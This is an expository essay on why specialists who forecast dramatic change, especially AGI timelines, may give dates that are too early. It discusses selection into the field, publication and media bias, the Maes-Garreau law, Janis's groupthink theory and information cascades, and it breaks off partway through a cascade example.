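# Selection bias and groupthink among forecasters of dramatic near-term change

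## Forecasts of dramatic change and how to tell whether they come too early

Forecasts of dramatic change predict developments that would transform the economy, science or daily life, such as machines that can do most human work or a treatment that halts ageing. The people who study such a development most closely tend to predict that it will come soonest. Artificial intelligence is the best-documented case. Some AI researchers work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. In *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, Grace (2015) analysed a collection of public predictions about human-level AI and found that the median date was 18 years earlier among AGI researchers than among other AI researchers.

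AGI researchers may predict earlier dates than their colleagues because they see evidence that has yet to reach the others, or because people who already expected AGI soon chose to work on it. Grace compared the shapes of the two groups' predictions to help tell these explanations apart. Selection ought to make the AGI researchers' dates resemble the early part of everyone else's, while knowledge might squeeze them into a narrower band. Both explanations roughly fitted the data, so the comparison settled little. The answer matters to anyone who wants to use the forecasts, because knowledge would be a reason to move towards the specialists' date and selection would be a reason to discount it.

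### Kinds of forecaster

A specialist is someone who works on the change in question or regularly forecasts it. The word covers people with very different knowledge and motives.

Professional futurists advise companies and governments about the long-term future. UnHerd, a British online magazine, wrote that the trade has its own jargon and frameworks for assessing "foresight competency", and that most futurists would say they "don't make predictions". One futurist organisation published a report in which ageing becomes a "treatable pathology", but gave no date. When asked about earlier publications, a spokesperson said the organisation no longer kept them. Nobody can show that undated forecasts like this come too early or too late.

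AI researchers know the technology at first hand, but most work on narrow problems and few forecast regularly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Company leaders, who raise money on the strength of their predictions, give much earlier dates, and the RAND review counts some of them among the forecasters who expect AGI within one to four years. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, says company leaders have the best view of the next generation of AI but leave AGI poorly defined.

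Superforecasters are people who ranked among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Most are generalists, so they make a natural comparison with specialists. They earned their records mainly on geopolitical and economic questions with near deadlines. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a discussion of a 2022 tournament on risks to humanity, finds limited evidence that their skill extends to technical subjects, distant dates or unprecedented events. Experts in that tournament gave higher estimates than superforecasters on most questions, and the two groups disagreed most about AI. The groups can overlap, because a superforecaster who takes up AI becomes a specialist. 80,000 Hours points out that members of Samotsvety, a highly rated forecasting team, stand out for their interest in AI. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI systems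 now equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions, but researchers don't yet know how far that success extends to unusual ones.

Specialists do not always give the earliest date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert put AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public, and found much more disagreement within each group than between groups. Sarma and colleagues similarly describe people with the same training, organisation and data who reach very different conclusions about timing.

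### What a timeline contains

A timeline is a person's forecast of when a particular development will happen. A full timeline is a probability distribution, which divides 100% among all the possible dates and "never". The table gives an invented example of a timeline made at the end of 2026.

| Period | Chance in each year | Chance that the event has happened by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
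| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 9% | 14% |
| 2029 | 12% | 26% |
| 2030 | 9% | 35% |
| 2031 | 8% | 43% |
| 2032 | 7% | 50% |
| 2033–2037 | 4% | 70% |
| 2038–2047 | 2% | 90% |
| Later, or never | 10% in total | – |

The forecaster's mode, or most likely single year for the event, is 2029. The median, the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance, is the end of 2032, and the 90% point is the end of 2047. These dates span 18 years but all belong to one person's forecast. The mode comes first because the event cannot happen in the past but could easily come decades later, which gives the distribution a long tail to the right. The same forecaster puts the odds at nearly three to one that the event will not have happened by the end of 2029.

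People often mix these dates up. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set the superhuman AI scenario in *AI 2027* around their modal year, though their medians were later. Several newspapers then compared the old mode with a newer median and reported a delay. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* sets out to correct this error. Looser statements are even easier to confuse. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, notes that one person may "predict" the year in which human-level AI becomes more likely than not, and another the year in which it seems almost certain.

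A forecast date can also depend on a condition that people leave out when they repeat it. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an 80% chance that most of its panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, their median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. A single forecaster with these figures would give AGI an overall chance of 40% by 2050, which is half of 80%, and would not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

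"Median forecast" may mean one person's 50% date or the middle of a group's answers. In the main series of surveys of AI researchers, respondents give three pairs of year and probability for a milestone. To find the group's median, analysts fit a continuous distribution to each person's answers and then combine the distributions. Adamczewski (2024) stresses in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement.

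The definition of the event can matter more than any of this, because a supposed optimist and a supposed sceptic may have answered different questions. In the 2023 survey, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues add that framing a question differently, with the event held fixed, can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

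### Judging forecasts by what happens

Suppose the hypothetical event happens in 2045. The forecaster gave the years from 2038 to 2047 a 20% chance, so this is about as surprising as any other one-in-five event. Arrival in 2027 would be more surprising, at 5%. Neither outcome would refute the forecast, because a single outcome can do that only if the forecaster had called it impossible. A single outcome is still some evidence. If a rival had given the same ten years a 40% chance, arrival in 2045 would double the odds in favour of the rival's forecast.

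Bias becomes visible over many forecasts. If a forecaster's median dates are neither too early nor too late on the whole, about half of the events should happen by those dates. If eight of twenty unrelated events have happened by their median dates, bad luck could easily explain the shortfall, because an unbiased forecaster would do that badly or worse about 25% of the time. If only four have happened, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because an unbiased forecaster would do that badly or worse only about 6 times in 1,000.

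That arithmetic works only if the events are independent. The outcomes of twenty AI forecasts from the same month are linked, because one unexpected advance can shift them all. An observer may therefore learn little more from them than from two or three independent forecasts.

When an event has not yet happened, checking the forecasts whose dates have passed can reveal only those that were too early. By 2010, a median date of 2000 for human-level AI had proved too early, but it was too soon to tell whether 2060 was as well. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. Forecasters can be scored on nearer milestones instead, but their accuracy on those may not carry over to more distant events. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected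 it later were about equally accurate in predicting a single year's progress.

Forecasts can be checked before the outcome is known by looking for predictable revisions. A forecaster who expects to raise a probability next month already has a reason to raise it today, so the probability of an event by a fixed date should not drift in a direction that the forecaster could have foreseen. *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, applies this idea to well-known AI forecasters. Most moved their medians earlier between 2023 and 2025, several moved them later during 2025, and everyone who revised in the first months of 2026 moved earlier again. The post's author admitted to feeling that they knew which way the next revision would go, which is a warning sign by this standard.

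Median dates need more care than probabilities. If 2029 ends without the hypothetical event, the forecaster's median should move from the end of 2032 to the spring of 2036, even with no other news, because the earliest possible dates have been ruled out. This later median is consistent with the original forecast, so giving it is not an admission of error.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, events given 30% about 30% of the time, and so on. The Brier score is a broader measure of accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For a forecast of 80%:

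- the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

If the event happens in one of two such forecasts, the average score is 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 50%. If it happens eight times in ten, as the forecaster claimed, the average falls to 0.16. Squaring the errors also means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is *p* but reports *q* should expect a score of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest when *q* equals *p*.

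A weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated but not useful. The Brier score also rewards telling wet days from dry ones, but it doesn't show whether forecasts come too early or too late, because squaring removes the sign of the error. To find that out, an observer has to compare the average probability with the share of events that happened. If a forecaster gave an average of 70% to claims of the form "this will happen by 2025" and 40% of them came true, the forecasts were too early, whereas a share of 90% would mean they were too late.

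Forecasters fairly often expect change later than it comes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI developments and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had expected too little progress, while company leaders had mostly expected slightly too much.

### Selection bias and groupthink

A score can show that a group's dates come too early without showing why. Selection bias is error that arises when the chance of a person or statement entering a sample is related to the answer they give. Groupthink, a term from the psychologist Irving Janis, is a cohesive group's drive to agree, which keeps it from properly weighing alternatives.

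Selection can bias a set of forecasts even when no forecaster has influenced another or changed their mind. AI Impacts (2015) imagines ten people who write books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of the century. Only the five who expect it before 2050 mention it. A reader who collects their predictions finds them centred on the 2020s, although the expectations of all ten centre on 2050.

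Groupthink can bias even a group chosen at random. Suppose an organiser picks ten people by lot and asks them to agree on one date over a weekend. The first speaker says 2035 with great confidence. The others keep their doubts to themselves to preserve the good mood, and the group reports 2035. If the first speaker had said 2090, the same pressure would have made the answer late. A wider search for authors would correct the bias in the collection of books, but a larger group chosen by lot could still fall into groupthink.

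Even in a single forecaster's history, it is hard to tell whether other people's evidence or only their confidence changed the forecast. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, used to discount early dates for AGI because AI safety attracts people who already believe in them. In 2024 his own median moved from 2038 to 2035. Looking back for the AI Futures Project, he thought the change came at least partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines. Either kind of influence could explain his new date.

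### Four explanations

There are four possible explanations for the specialists' early dates. People who expect a change soon may be more likely to enter the field and more likely to be heard. Members of close communities may talk each other into agreement. Experts may keep unorthodox forecasts to themselves, so that what they publish differs from what they believe. Or specialists may know more than outsiders. Several of these can be true at once, since a field may attract optimists who then learn things that outsiders do not know.

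## The view that selection makes specialists' dates too early

Selection can favour early dates at three stages. People choose whether to work on a technology and whether to say publicly when they expect it to arrive, and editors and audiences choose whom to listen to.

### Who enters a field

According to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, when a person expects human-level AI depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on unrelated things, such as general optimism or their understanding of technological history. Optimists are more likely to enter AI research, and people who think human-level AI is close are more likely to go on to work on AGI. These people would have tended to predict early dates whatever they learned afterwards.

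Fear can draw people into the field in the same way. Someone who expects dangerous AI in ten years has a strong reason to work on the danger now, while someone who expects it in two hundred years has hardly any.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. A large group of people each estimate the wait for some event. They are all equally informed, so the differences between their estimates are noise. The median estimate is 40 years, and the estimates follow a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve. One standard deviation is a factor of two, so about two-thirds of the group expect a wait of between 20 and 80 years.

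Suppose first that everyone who expects the event within 20 years joins the field, and nobody else does.

- Twenty years is half of 40, so it lies one standard deviation below the median. About 16% of the group fall below that point.
- The median joiner has half of the joiners on each side, and so stands at the point below which 8% of the whole group fall.
- On a bell curve that point is 1.41 standard deviations below the middle. The median joiner therefore expects a wait of 40 ÷ 2^1.41, or about 15 years.

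Real fields are not so strict. Suppose instead that anyone may join, but each halving of the expected wait doubles the chance of joining. Someone who expects 20 years is then twice as likely to join as someone who expects 40. If *z* is a person's distance from the median in standard deviations, their expected wait is 40 × 2^*z* years and their chance of joining is proportional to 2^(−*z*). Multiplying the bell curve, e^(−*z*²/2), by that chance gives another bell curve of the same width, centred 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) standard deviations lower. The joiners' median is 40 ÷ 2^0.69, or about 25 years.

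| Expected wait | Everyone | Joiners under the 20-year cut-off | Joiners if each halving doubles the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 2% | 14% | 10% |
| 10–20 years | 14% | 86% | 28% |
| 20–40 years | 34% | – | 38% |
| 40–80 years | 34% | – | 20% |
| 80–160 years | 14% | – | 4% |
| Over 160 years | 2% | – | under 1% |
| **Median** | **40 years** | **15 years** | **25 years** |

People inside the field would find the gentler rule hard to notice. About a quarter of those who join still expect to wait more than 40 years, so a newcomer would meet plenty of sceptics and hear a lot of debate, even though the median forecast would be 15 years too early.

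The size of the error depends heavily on how much people disagree before selection. If a standard deviation were half a doubling, the gentler rule would lower the median from 40 years to about 35, and if it were two doublings, to about 6. Selection therefore biases the median most when the evidence is thin and honest estimates range from a decade to a century or more.

The example also assumes that nobody learns anything after joining. In a real field, good evidence should move people who expect early dates and people who expect late ones towards the same date, and the effect of who joined would fade. AI Impacts therefore limits its argument to forecasts that rest on personal judgement, because an explicit procedure that others can check leaves less room for the forecaster's temperament. It thought that AI forecasts depended heavily on judgement.

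### The MIRI dataset

Much of the evidence on selection among AI forecasters comes from the collection of public predictions in which Grace found the 18-year gap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, commissioned the collection, which originally held 95 predictions with dates. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results, predictions that the same person had repeated within ten years and some entries that seemed to come from biased collecting, as its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* explains. It then added a few missing predictions, which brought the total to 65.

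People seldom say in public when they think the chance of human-level AI will reach 50%, so AI Impacts had to interpret their statements. For each statement, it recorded the earliest year by which the speaker implied that human-level AI was more likely than not, the latest year by which the speaker implied that it was less likely than not, or both. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both dates, while "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the second.

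This coding can make people look more sceptical than they are. Someone who remarks that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 is recorded as predicting 3000, even if they expect it by 2050. An earlier analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala took the midpoint of any range, so "within 100 years" could count as 50 years. The overall median for the edited collection is 2030 using their method and 2037 using the first of AI Impacts' dates.

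AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* uses that first date to compare four kinds of forecaster. The table lists its medians for statements since 2000 and the number of statements from each group.

| Group | Statements | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |
| All | 41 | 2042 |

Selection would produce this order, with the earliest dates coming from the people most committed to the idea of a transformed future. But the numbers are small, and with only six "others", one or two different people could have moved their median by decades. Grace says a colleague sorted people into the groups quickly, using his own knowledge and some web searches, and probably already knew some of the dates. She suspected that he may have classed people as futurists just because they sounded confident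 about futuristic technology. The statements also span at least twelve years, and AI Impacts had not checked whether the AGI researchers had spoken earlier than the others.

A mild tendency for people who expect the event sooner to become AGI researchers would be enough to produce the gap between AGI and AI researchers. Counted from 2010, the median wait is 41 years for AI researchers and 23 for AGI researchers, close to the 40 and 25 years that the gentler rule gives. That rule also implies that 76% of those who join expect the event sooner than the median person outside the field. Grace found that about 85% of AGI researchers gave earlier dates than the median AI researcher, but with only 13 AGI researchers, the difference is one person.

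Specialists' early dates fit the selection explanation, but that does not show that selection caused them. Besides knowing more, AGI researchers may underestimate how long their own projects will take (the planning fallacy), which would give them early dates even if people had joined the field at random.

AI Impacts says that the bias "appears to be decades", but its argument shows only that the bias could be that large. It reasons that selection can account for at most the whole gap between groups, which is about two decades between AGI and AI researchers and several more between AI researchers and everyone else. Part of each gap also arises because the optimists' departure makes the dates of the remaining group slightly too late, although this effect is small because far more people stay out of a field than enter it.

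Sorting people into professions biases the overall picture only when some groups predict more often than others. If everyone in the world made exactly one prediction, it would not matter which of them had become AGI researchers. But AI and AGI researchers made 29 of the 41 statements since 2000. They were also the target of 80% of the surveys that AI Impacts had recorded, and around half of those went to AGI researchers in particular. Pooling such predictions gives the optimists much more weight than their numbers alone would justify, and whether they should have it depends on how much more they know than other people.

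Some evidence suggests that selection at entry has a weaker effect. In a survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, AI Impacts found little difference between people in computer science and those elsewhere in academia. The Forecasting Research Institute's recent expert panel gave a median date for AGI three years later than the superforecasters' median, whereas selection alone would have made it earlier. Selection at entry may matter most in small subfields that people join because of a belief about the future, such as AGI research before 2015, and less in a large profession that people join for many reasons.

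### Who speaks

Most people who have an opinion about a future technology never publish it. Publication bias is the tendency for some forecasts to be stated, printed or recorded more often than others. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes several ways this bias could favour early dates for AI.

People like to say things that others do not already believe. AI Impacts notes that more web pages say homeopathy works than say it doesn't, though this probably does not reflect what most people think. Similarly, a researcher who expects nothing unusual for sixty years has little reason to write an article about it. This should favour very late dates as well as very early ones, since "never" is also a striking prediction. A second tendency favours only early dates, because an event ten years away is more worrying than the same event a century away. People who expect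 it soon therefore talk about it more, and publishers are probably keener to print their work.

People who compile forecasts can add errors of their own. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet that none would. (To pass the test, a machine must persuade people in conversation that it is human.) The MIRI collection recorded a prediction for Kurzweil but not for Kapor, because saying that something won't happen by 2029 doesn't look like a prediction.

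The same mistake can fill a dataset with whatever year an interviewer happened to choose. The original collection contained several predictions of "70 years" from a group of people who apparently had to choose whether AI would arrive within 70 years, much later or never. Whoever compiled the data kept only the first answer. If a poll asks 100 people whether AI will arrive by 2080 and 30 say yes, keeping only the positive answers yields 30 predictions of 2080 and omits the views of the other 70 people. If the poll had asked about 2040 instead and 10 people had said yes, the same method would have yielded 10 predictions of 2040.

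A careful compiler of predictions can record both sides of a bet, but can't include sceptics who never made a prediction, such as a hypothetical author who leaves AI out of a book about 2050.

Surveys can be used to measure publication bias because they reach people who would not have volunteered a date. Answering takes little effort and is usually anonymous. Many participants also agree to take part before they see the questions, so their views on AI are less likely to affect whether they answer. If publication bias is strong, surveys should give later dates than public statements from similar people.

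AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements where it could. AI researchers interviewed by Alexander Kruel gave a median of 2062, eleven years later than AI researchers in the MIRI collection. A survey at AGI-09, a conference on AGI, gave 2040, seven years later than AGI researchers' public statements. Kruel's interviews with AGI researchers gave 2031, two years earlier than those statements. The largest difference, 23 years, was for people outside AI, who had made the fewest statements. Three other surveys fell within the range of the comparable statements. AI Impacts concluded that public statements give earlier dates than surveys, by about a decade or a little less.

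The true difference may be larger. A survey usually asks for the year in which the chance reaches 50%, but a public statement may concern a later year that the speaker happened to be discussing. Dates taken from such statements are later than the speakers' real medians, which hides part of the bias.

In Kruel's interviews, the dates given by AGI researchers and other AI researchers were 31 years apart, a wider gap than in the public statements. If AGI researchers' dates looked early mainly because the sceptics among them kept quiet, the gap should have narrowed when Kruel asked them directly. The interviews suggest that the gap comes more from who enters AGI research, or from what people learn there, than from who speaks publicly. This evidence is imperfect, because the interviews fall between a survey and a public statement, and AI Impacts counted them as both.

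Surveys of AI researchers cannot remove the effect of who chooses to enter the field. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected forecasts from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and checked whether some groups were more likely to take part than others. That check can show whether the respondents resemble AI researchers in general, but not what they would have predicted if they had gone into chemistry instead.

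### Who is heard

Economists have studied forecasters whose employers want attention. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, asked why professional forecasters regularly stray from the average forecast even though the average is nearly always more accurate. In their model, a forecaster's pay falls with the square of the error and rises with publicity, which is split among those who name the right figure.

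Suppose forty forecasters all know that growth next year has a 50% chance of being 2%, a 25% chance of being 1% and a 25% chance of being 3%. If they care only about accuracy, all forty say 2%. If they care only about publicity, a prize split among those who turn out to be right, each forecaster who says 2% along with everyone else has a 50% chance of getting one-fortieth of it, or one-eightieth on average. A single forecaster who switched to 3% would have a 25% chance of winning the whole prize, which is worth twenty times as much. Others would then switch too, until twenty said 2%, ten said 1% and ten said 3%. Each could then expect one-fortieth of the prize, and nobody would gain by moving. Half of the forecasters would be publishing a figure they consider less likely than 2%, and an outsider would mistake the spread for a real difference of opinion.

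Laster and colleagues tested the idea on 1,197 forecasts of American growth, published between 1976 and 1995 in the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*. They expected industrial companies to value accuracy because they use forecasts for planning, and independent consultants to value publicity because they have to attract clients. The independents' forecasts differed from the average forecast by 0.82 percentage points, and the industrial companies' by 0.37. Only one of the 38 firms with long records beat the average forecast over the whole period. Overconfidence could explain some of the independents' larger gap, since people who set up their own forecasting firms may trust their own judgement too much. The type of employer explained only a tenth of the variation in how far forecasters differed from the average.

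In this model, publicity scatters forecasts in both directions. When too many people say 3%, a forecaster can get more publicity by saying 1%, and the average stays close to the truth. The data fit the model, since no major type of employer had forecasts consistently above or below the average. If forecasts of dramatic change worked the same way, publicity would produce as many startlingly late dates as startlingly early ones, and the middle of the group would still be reliable.

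Dates for a new technology may be less balanced. Growth figures come out every year, so the winner can enjoy the prize at once. Someone who correctly says that a technology will arrive in 2090 will probably not live to receive it, while someone who says 2030 might. A forecaster may not need to be right, either. Laster and colleagues mention the "Rolodex hypothesis", on which journalists keep the numbers of people with reliably extreme views and call them when they need one for a story. Forecasters then have an incentive to take whichever extreme makes the better story, and a prediction that machines will take people's jobs in five years makes a better story than a prediction that they won't for a century.

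The psychologist Philip Tetlock found signs of this in about twenty years of scoring experts' forecasts of political and economic events. His results favoured the view that the media prefer pundits who cater to popular prejudices over the view that competition for airtime weeds out bad forecasters. He sets out both views in The Jerusalem Post's *The problem with punditry*. CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) reports that the only consistent difference he found between better and worse experts was fame, with the more famous doing worse.

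Tetlock explained the media's preference in an interview, Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, using the example of a television producer choosing between two guests. One confidently predicts a fundamentalist coup in Saudi Arabia within a couple of years. The other describes forces on both sides and concludes that things will probably stay as they are. The first guest, who expects dramatic change soon, makes better television. Tetlock added that people in general expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term.

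Tetlock's evidence concerns elections, wars and economies, and he did not test whether famous people give earlier dates for new technologies. He found that more famous forecasters tended to be more overconfident, but sceptics can be overconfident too. He says that pundits with one big idea include both "boomsters" and "doomsters". For AI, however, both groups tend to expect dramatic change soon and disagree about whether it will be welcome.

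Choosing experts by their past successes may not help. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that a correct forecast of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Suppose ten reckless forecasters predict a market crash every year, while ninety careful ones predict it only when the evidence is strong. If a crash comes and nine of the careful forecasters predicted it, more than half of those who were right are reckless. Denrell and Fang found the pattern in laboratory experiments and in published forecasts of interest rates and inflation. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, the well-known experts who had succeeded by going against the consensus were the worst forecasters over the long term. One famous early success is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster's next early date will be right.

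The effects of the three stages compound. In the example of the 40-year event, suppose that each halving of the expected wait doubles the chance of joining the field, a member's chance of speaking in public, and a speaker's chance of being heard. The median then falls from 40 years to 25 among members of the field, 15 among those who speak, and between 9 and 10 among those whom the public hears. The real effect of speaking looks weaker. Counted from 2010, the wait is about a fifth shorter among those who made public statements than among Kruel's AI researchers, whereas the assumed doubling would make it almost two-fifths shorter. The effect of the third stage is the hardest to estimate because the best evidence about it comes from forecasts of growth, prices and politics.

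### The Maes-Garreau law

If hope draws people into a field, it might also affect the dates they predict. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues expected to escape death by copying their minds into computers. For a talk in 1993, she gathered public predictions of when this would become possible and found that the dates matched the years in which the predictors would turn seventy. The journalist Joel Garreau later suggested that people tend to expect other plausible technologies within their lifetimes too.

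Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired* magazine, named a law after Maes and Garreau in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published on The Technium. The law holds that most favourable predictions about future technology will fall within the predictor's lifetime. Maes had not kept her data, so Kelly collected predictions of the "singularity", the moment when superhuman AI makes the future unrecognisable. About half of the predictors expected it within their lifetimes, if they are generously assumed to live to 100.

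That is weak support, because many people's forecasts would fit the law without any wishful thinking. In the earlier example, where the median wait is 40 years, a 35-year-old who expects to live to 80 has a 57% chance of placing the event within their lifetime. A stricter version of the law is easier to test. If people want to be saved at the last moment, as Maes's data suggested, their dates should cluster just before their expected deaths.

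Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, looked for that cluster in the original MIRI collection. For the 55 predictions where they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, they compared the expected year of death with the predicted year of human-level AI. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts reached the same conclusion from the edited data by comparing predictors' ages with how long they expected to wait for AI. If people expected AI around the time of their own deaths, a 60-year-old would expect to wait about thirty years less than a 30-year-old, but the correlation between age and expected wait was −0.017, practically zero.

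These tests count against only one form of wishful thinking about human-level AI. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* notes that human-level AI would not in itself save anyone from dying, whereas mind uploading might. The law could still hold for predictions about uploading, where Maes first noticed it, or about treatments that halt ageing.

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for another old joke, that AI is always about twenty years away. Roughly a third of the predictions they labelled as expert put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. A date in that range is near enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but too distant to be proved wrong during the researcher's career. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a set of notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book, quotes him calling twenty years the "sweet spot" for people who predict radical change. According to the notes, selection is a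 worse problem than either of these habits, because most people who make predictions about AI already thought it worth their time.

The paper also mistakenly reported that experts and non-experts gave almost identical predictions, which would suggest that working in the field has no effect on people's dates. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that the comparison used a spreadsheet column that recorded how each person had reached a prediction and did not reliably identify experts. Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups.

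Armstrong then repeated the analysis with AI Impacts' four groups. Among AGI researchers, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. The data were very sparse. This pattern would appear if people with careers at stake chose convenient dates, but the entry model predicts it too, because a field that attracts people who expect a short wait will have many members who expect the event in about twenty years.

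### Incentives for short AI timelines

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at MIRI, made the harsher charge that active pressures were distorting beliefs about AI in favour of short timelines, and she compared the result to a scam. Companies attract money and staff by promising that AGI is near, and organisations that work on its dangers matter more if the danger is urgent. She did not think the people involved had to be consciously lying, since a pyramid scheme works the same way whether or not the person running it believes in it.

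Critics replied that the commercial motive could not explain most of the short timelines they knew of, because many of the people who held them worked at nonprofits with no AI products to sell. They added that the excessive optimism of businesses was no reason to believe the opposite. One response was that nonprofits and universities have incentives too, because they sell advice, and a technology that is both promising and dangerous increases the demand for it.

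The rejoinder is fair, but it weakens the charge as well as the reply. If every kind of organisation gains from short timelines, a motive alone is not enough to identify whose dates to discount. One would have to show that people with more to gain give earlier dates than equally informed people with less to gain. The early dates of company leaders do not show this, because these leaders both have more to gain and know more about the next systems.

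## The view that groups of forecasters talk themselves into agreement

Forecasters who specialise in the same subject usually know one another. They read the same reports, comment on each other's drafts and often hear a colleague's predicted date before they have worked out their own. If fifty of them agree, that may be much weaker evidence than agreement among fifty forecasters who don't know each other. Pressure to conform is one possible cause of such agreement, but people who feel no pressure and reason well can also end up repeating each other.

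### Janis's theory of groupthink

Irving Janis wanted to know how capable people could make disastrous decisions together. His best-known case in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) is the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, when President Kennedy and his advisers approved a plan to land about 1,400 Cuban exiles in Cuba. Fidel Castro's forces defeated them within three days. One adviser, the historian Arthur Schlesinger, had criticised the plan in writing but said little in the key meetings. The president's brother Robert took him aside and told him to stop objecting, because the president had made up his mind.

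Janis saw similar behaviour behind the failure to prepare for an attack on Pearl Harbor, the American advance into North Korea in 1950 and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He contrasted these with the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis, when many of the same advisers from the Bay of Pigs decided much more carefully.

In Janis's theory, groupthink needs a close-knit group, but closeness alone is not enough. The danger grows if the group has little contact with outsiders, if its members come from similar backgrounds, if it lacks a methodical way of weighing choices, or if its leader promotes a favourite option. Stress adds to it, especially after a recent failure. Janis expected eight symptoms under these conditions:

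- Members feel that the group cannot fail, and they take its morality for granted.
- They explain away warnings and hold stereotyped views of their opponents.
- They keep doubts to themselves, mistake silence for agreement, put pressure on dissenters and act as "mindguards" who shield the group from unwelcome information.

The group then examines few alternatives, overlooks the risks of the one it prefers and makes no plan for failure.

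Forecasting communities meet only some of these conditions. Their members often have similar backgrounds, and people who expect a dangerous technology soon are under stress. But a loose network of bloggers and researchers has no leader who can end a discussion, and it never has to agree on one date.

The theory has fared poorly in tests. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviewed the case studies and laboratory experiments that followed Janis's book. The case studies often found the symptoms, but most of them looked at decisions that the analysts already knew had gone badly, and hindsight makes symptoms easy to find. In the laboratory, close-knit groups seldom behaved as Janis predicted. In one experiment (Leana, 1985), members of loosely knit groups held back more information than members of close-knit ones, the opposite of what the theory implies. Groups did discuss fewer alternatives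 when their leaders pushed their own solution. Almost no studies had tested the whole chain from conditions to symptoms to bad decisions.

Baron (2005) similarly concluded in *So Right It's Wrong* that three decades of research did not support the link between Janis's conditions and groupthink. But he argued that the symptoms of groupthink are much more common than Janis believed and appear in ordinary groups without a crisis or close friendships. In his account, people need only identify with the group, recognise a view as the group's own and lack confidence in their own judgement.

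Baron's version applies to forecasters better than Janis's does, because few people trust their own answer about when AGI will arrive. It also makes groupthink harder to diagnose, because neither critics nor forecasters can settle the question by pointing to how well the forecasters know each other.

### Information cascades

In an information cascade, people rationally copy earlier choices and stop using their own evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) described the mechanism in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*.

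Suppose people decide one after another whether a technology will arrive within twenty years. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer two times in three. Each also hears the earlier answers, but not the evidence behind them. When the evidence on the two sides balances, people go with their own private evidence.

1. The first person follows their own evidence and says, for example, yes.
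2. The second person can work out what the first person's evidence was. If their own evidence also points to yes, they say yes. If it points to no, the two pieces balance, so they go with their own and say no. Either way, their answer reveals their evidence.
3. Suppose both have said yes. A third person whose evidence points to no is outnumbered by two to one, and says yes. They would also have said yes if their evidence had pointed that way, so the third answer tells listeners nothing.
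4. The fourth person therefore knows no more than the third did, and says yes too. So does everyone after that.

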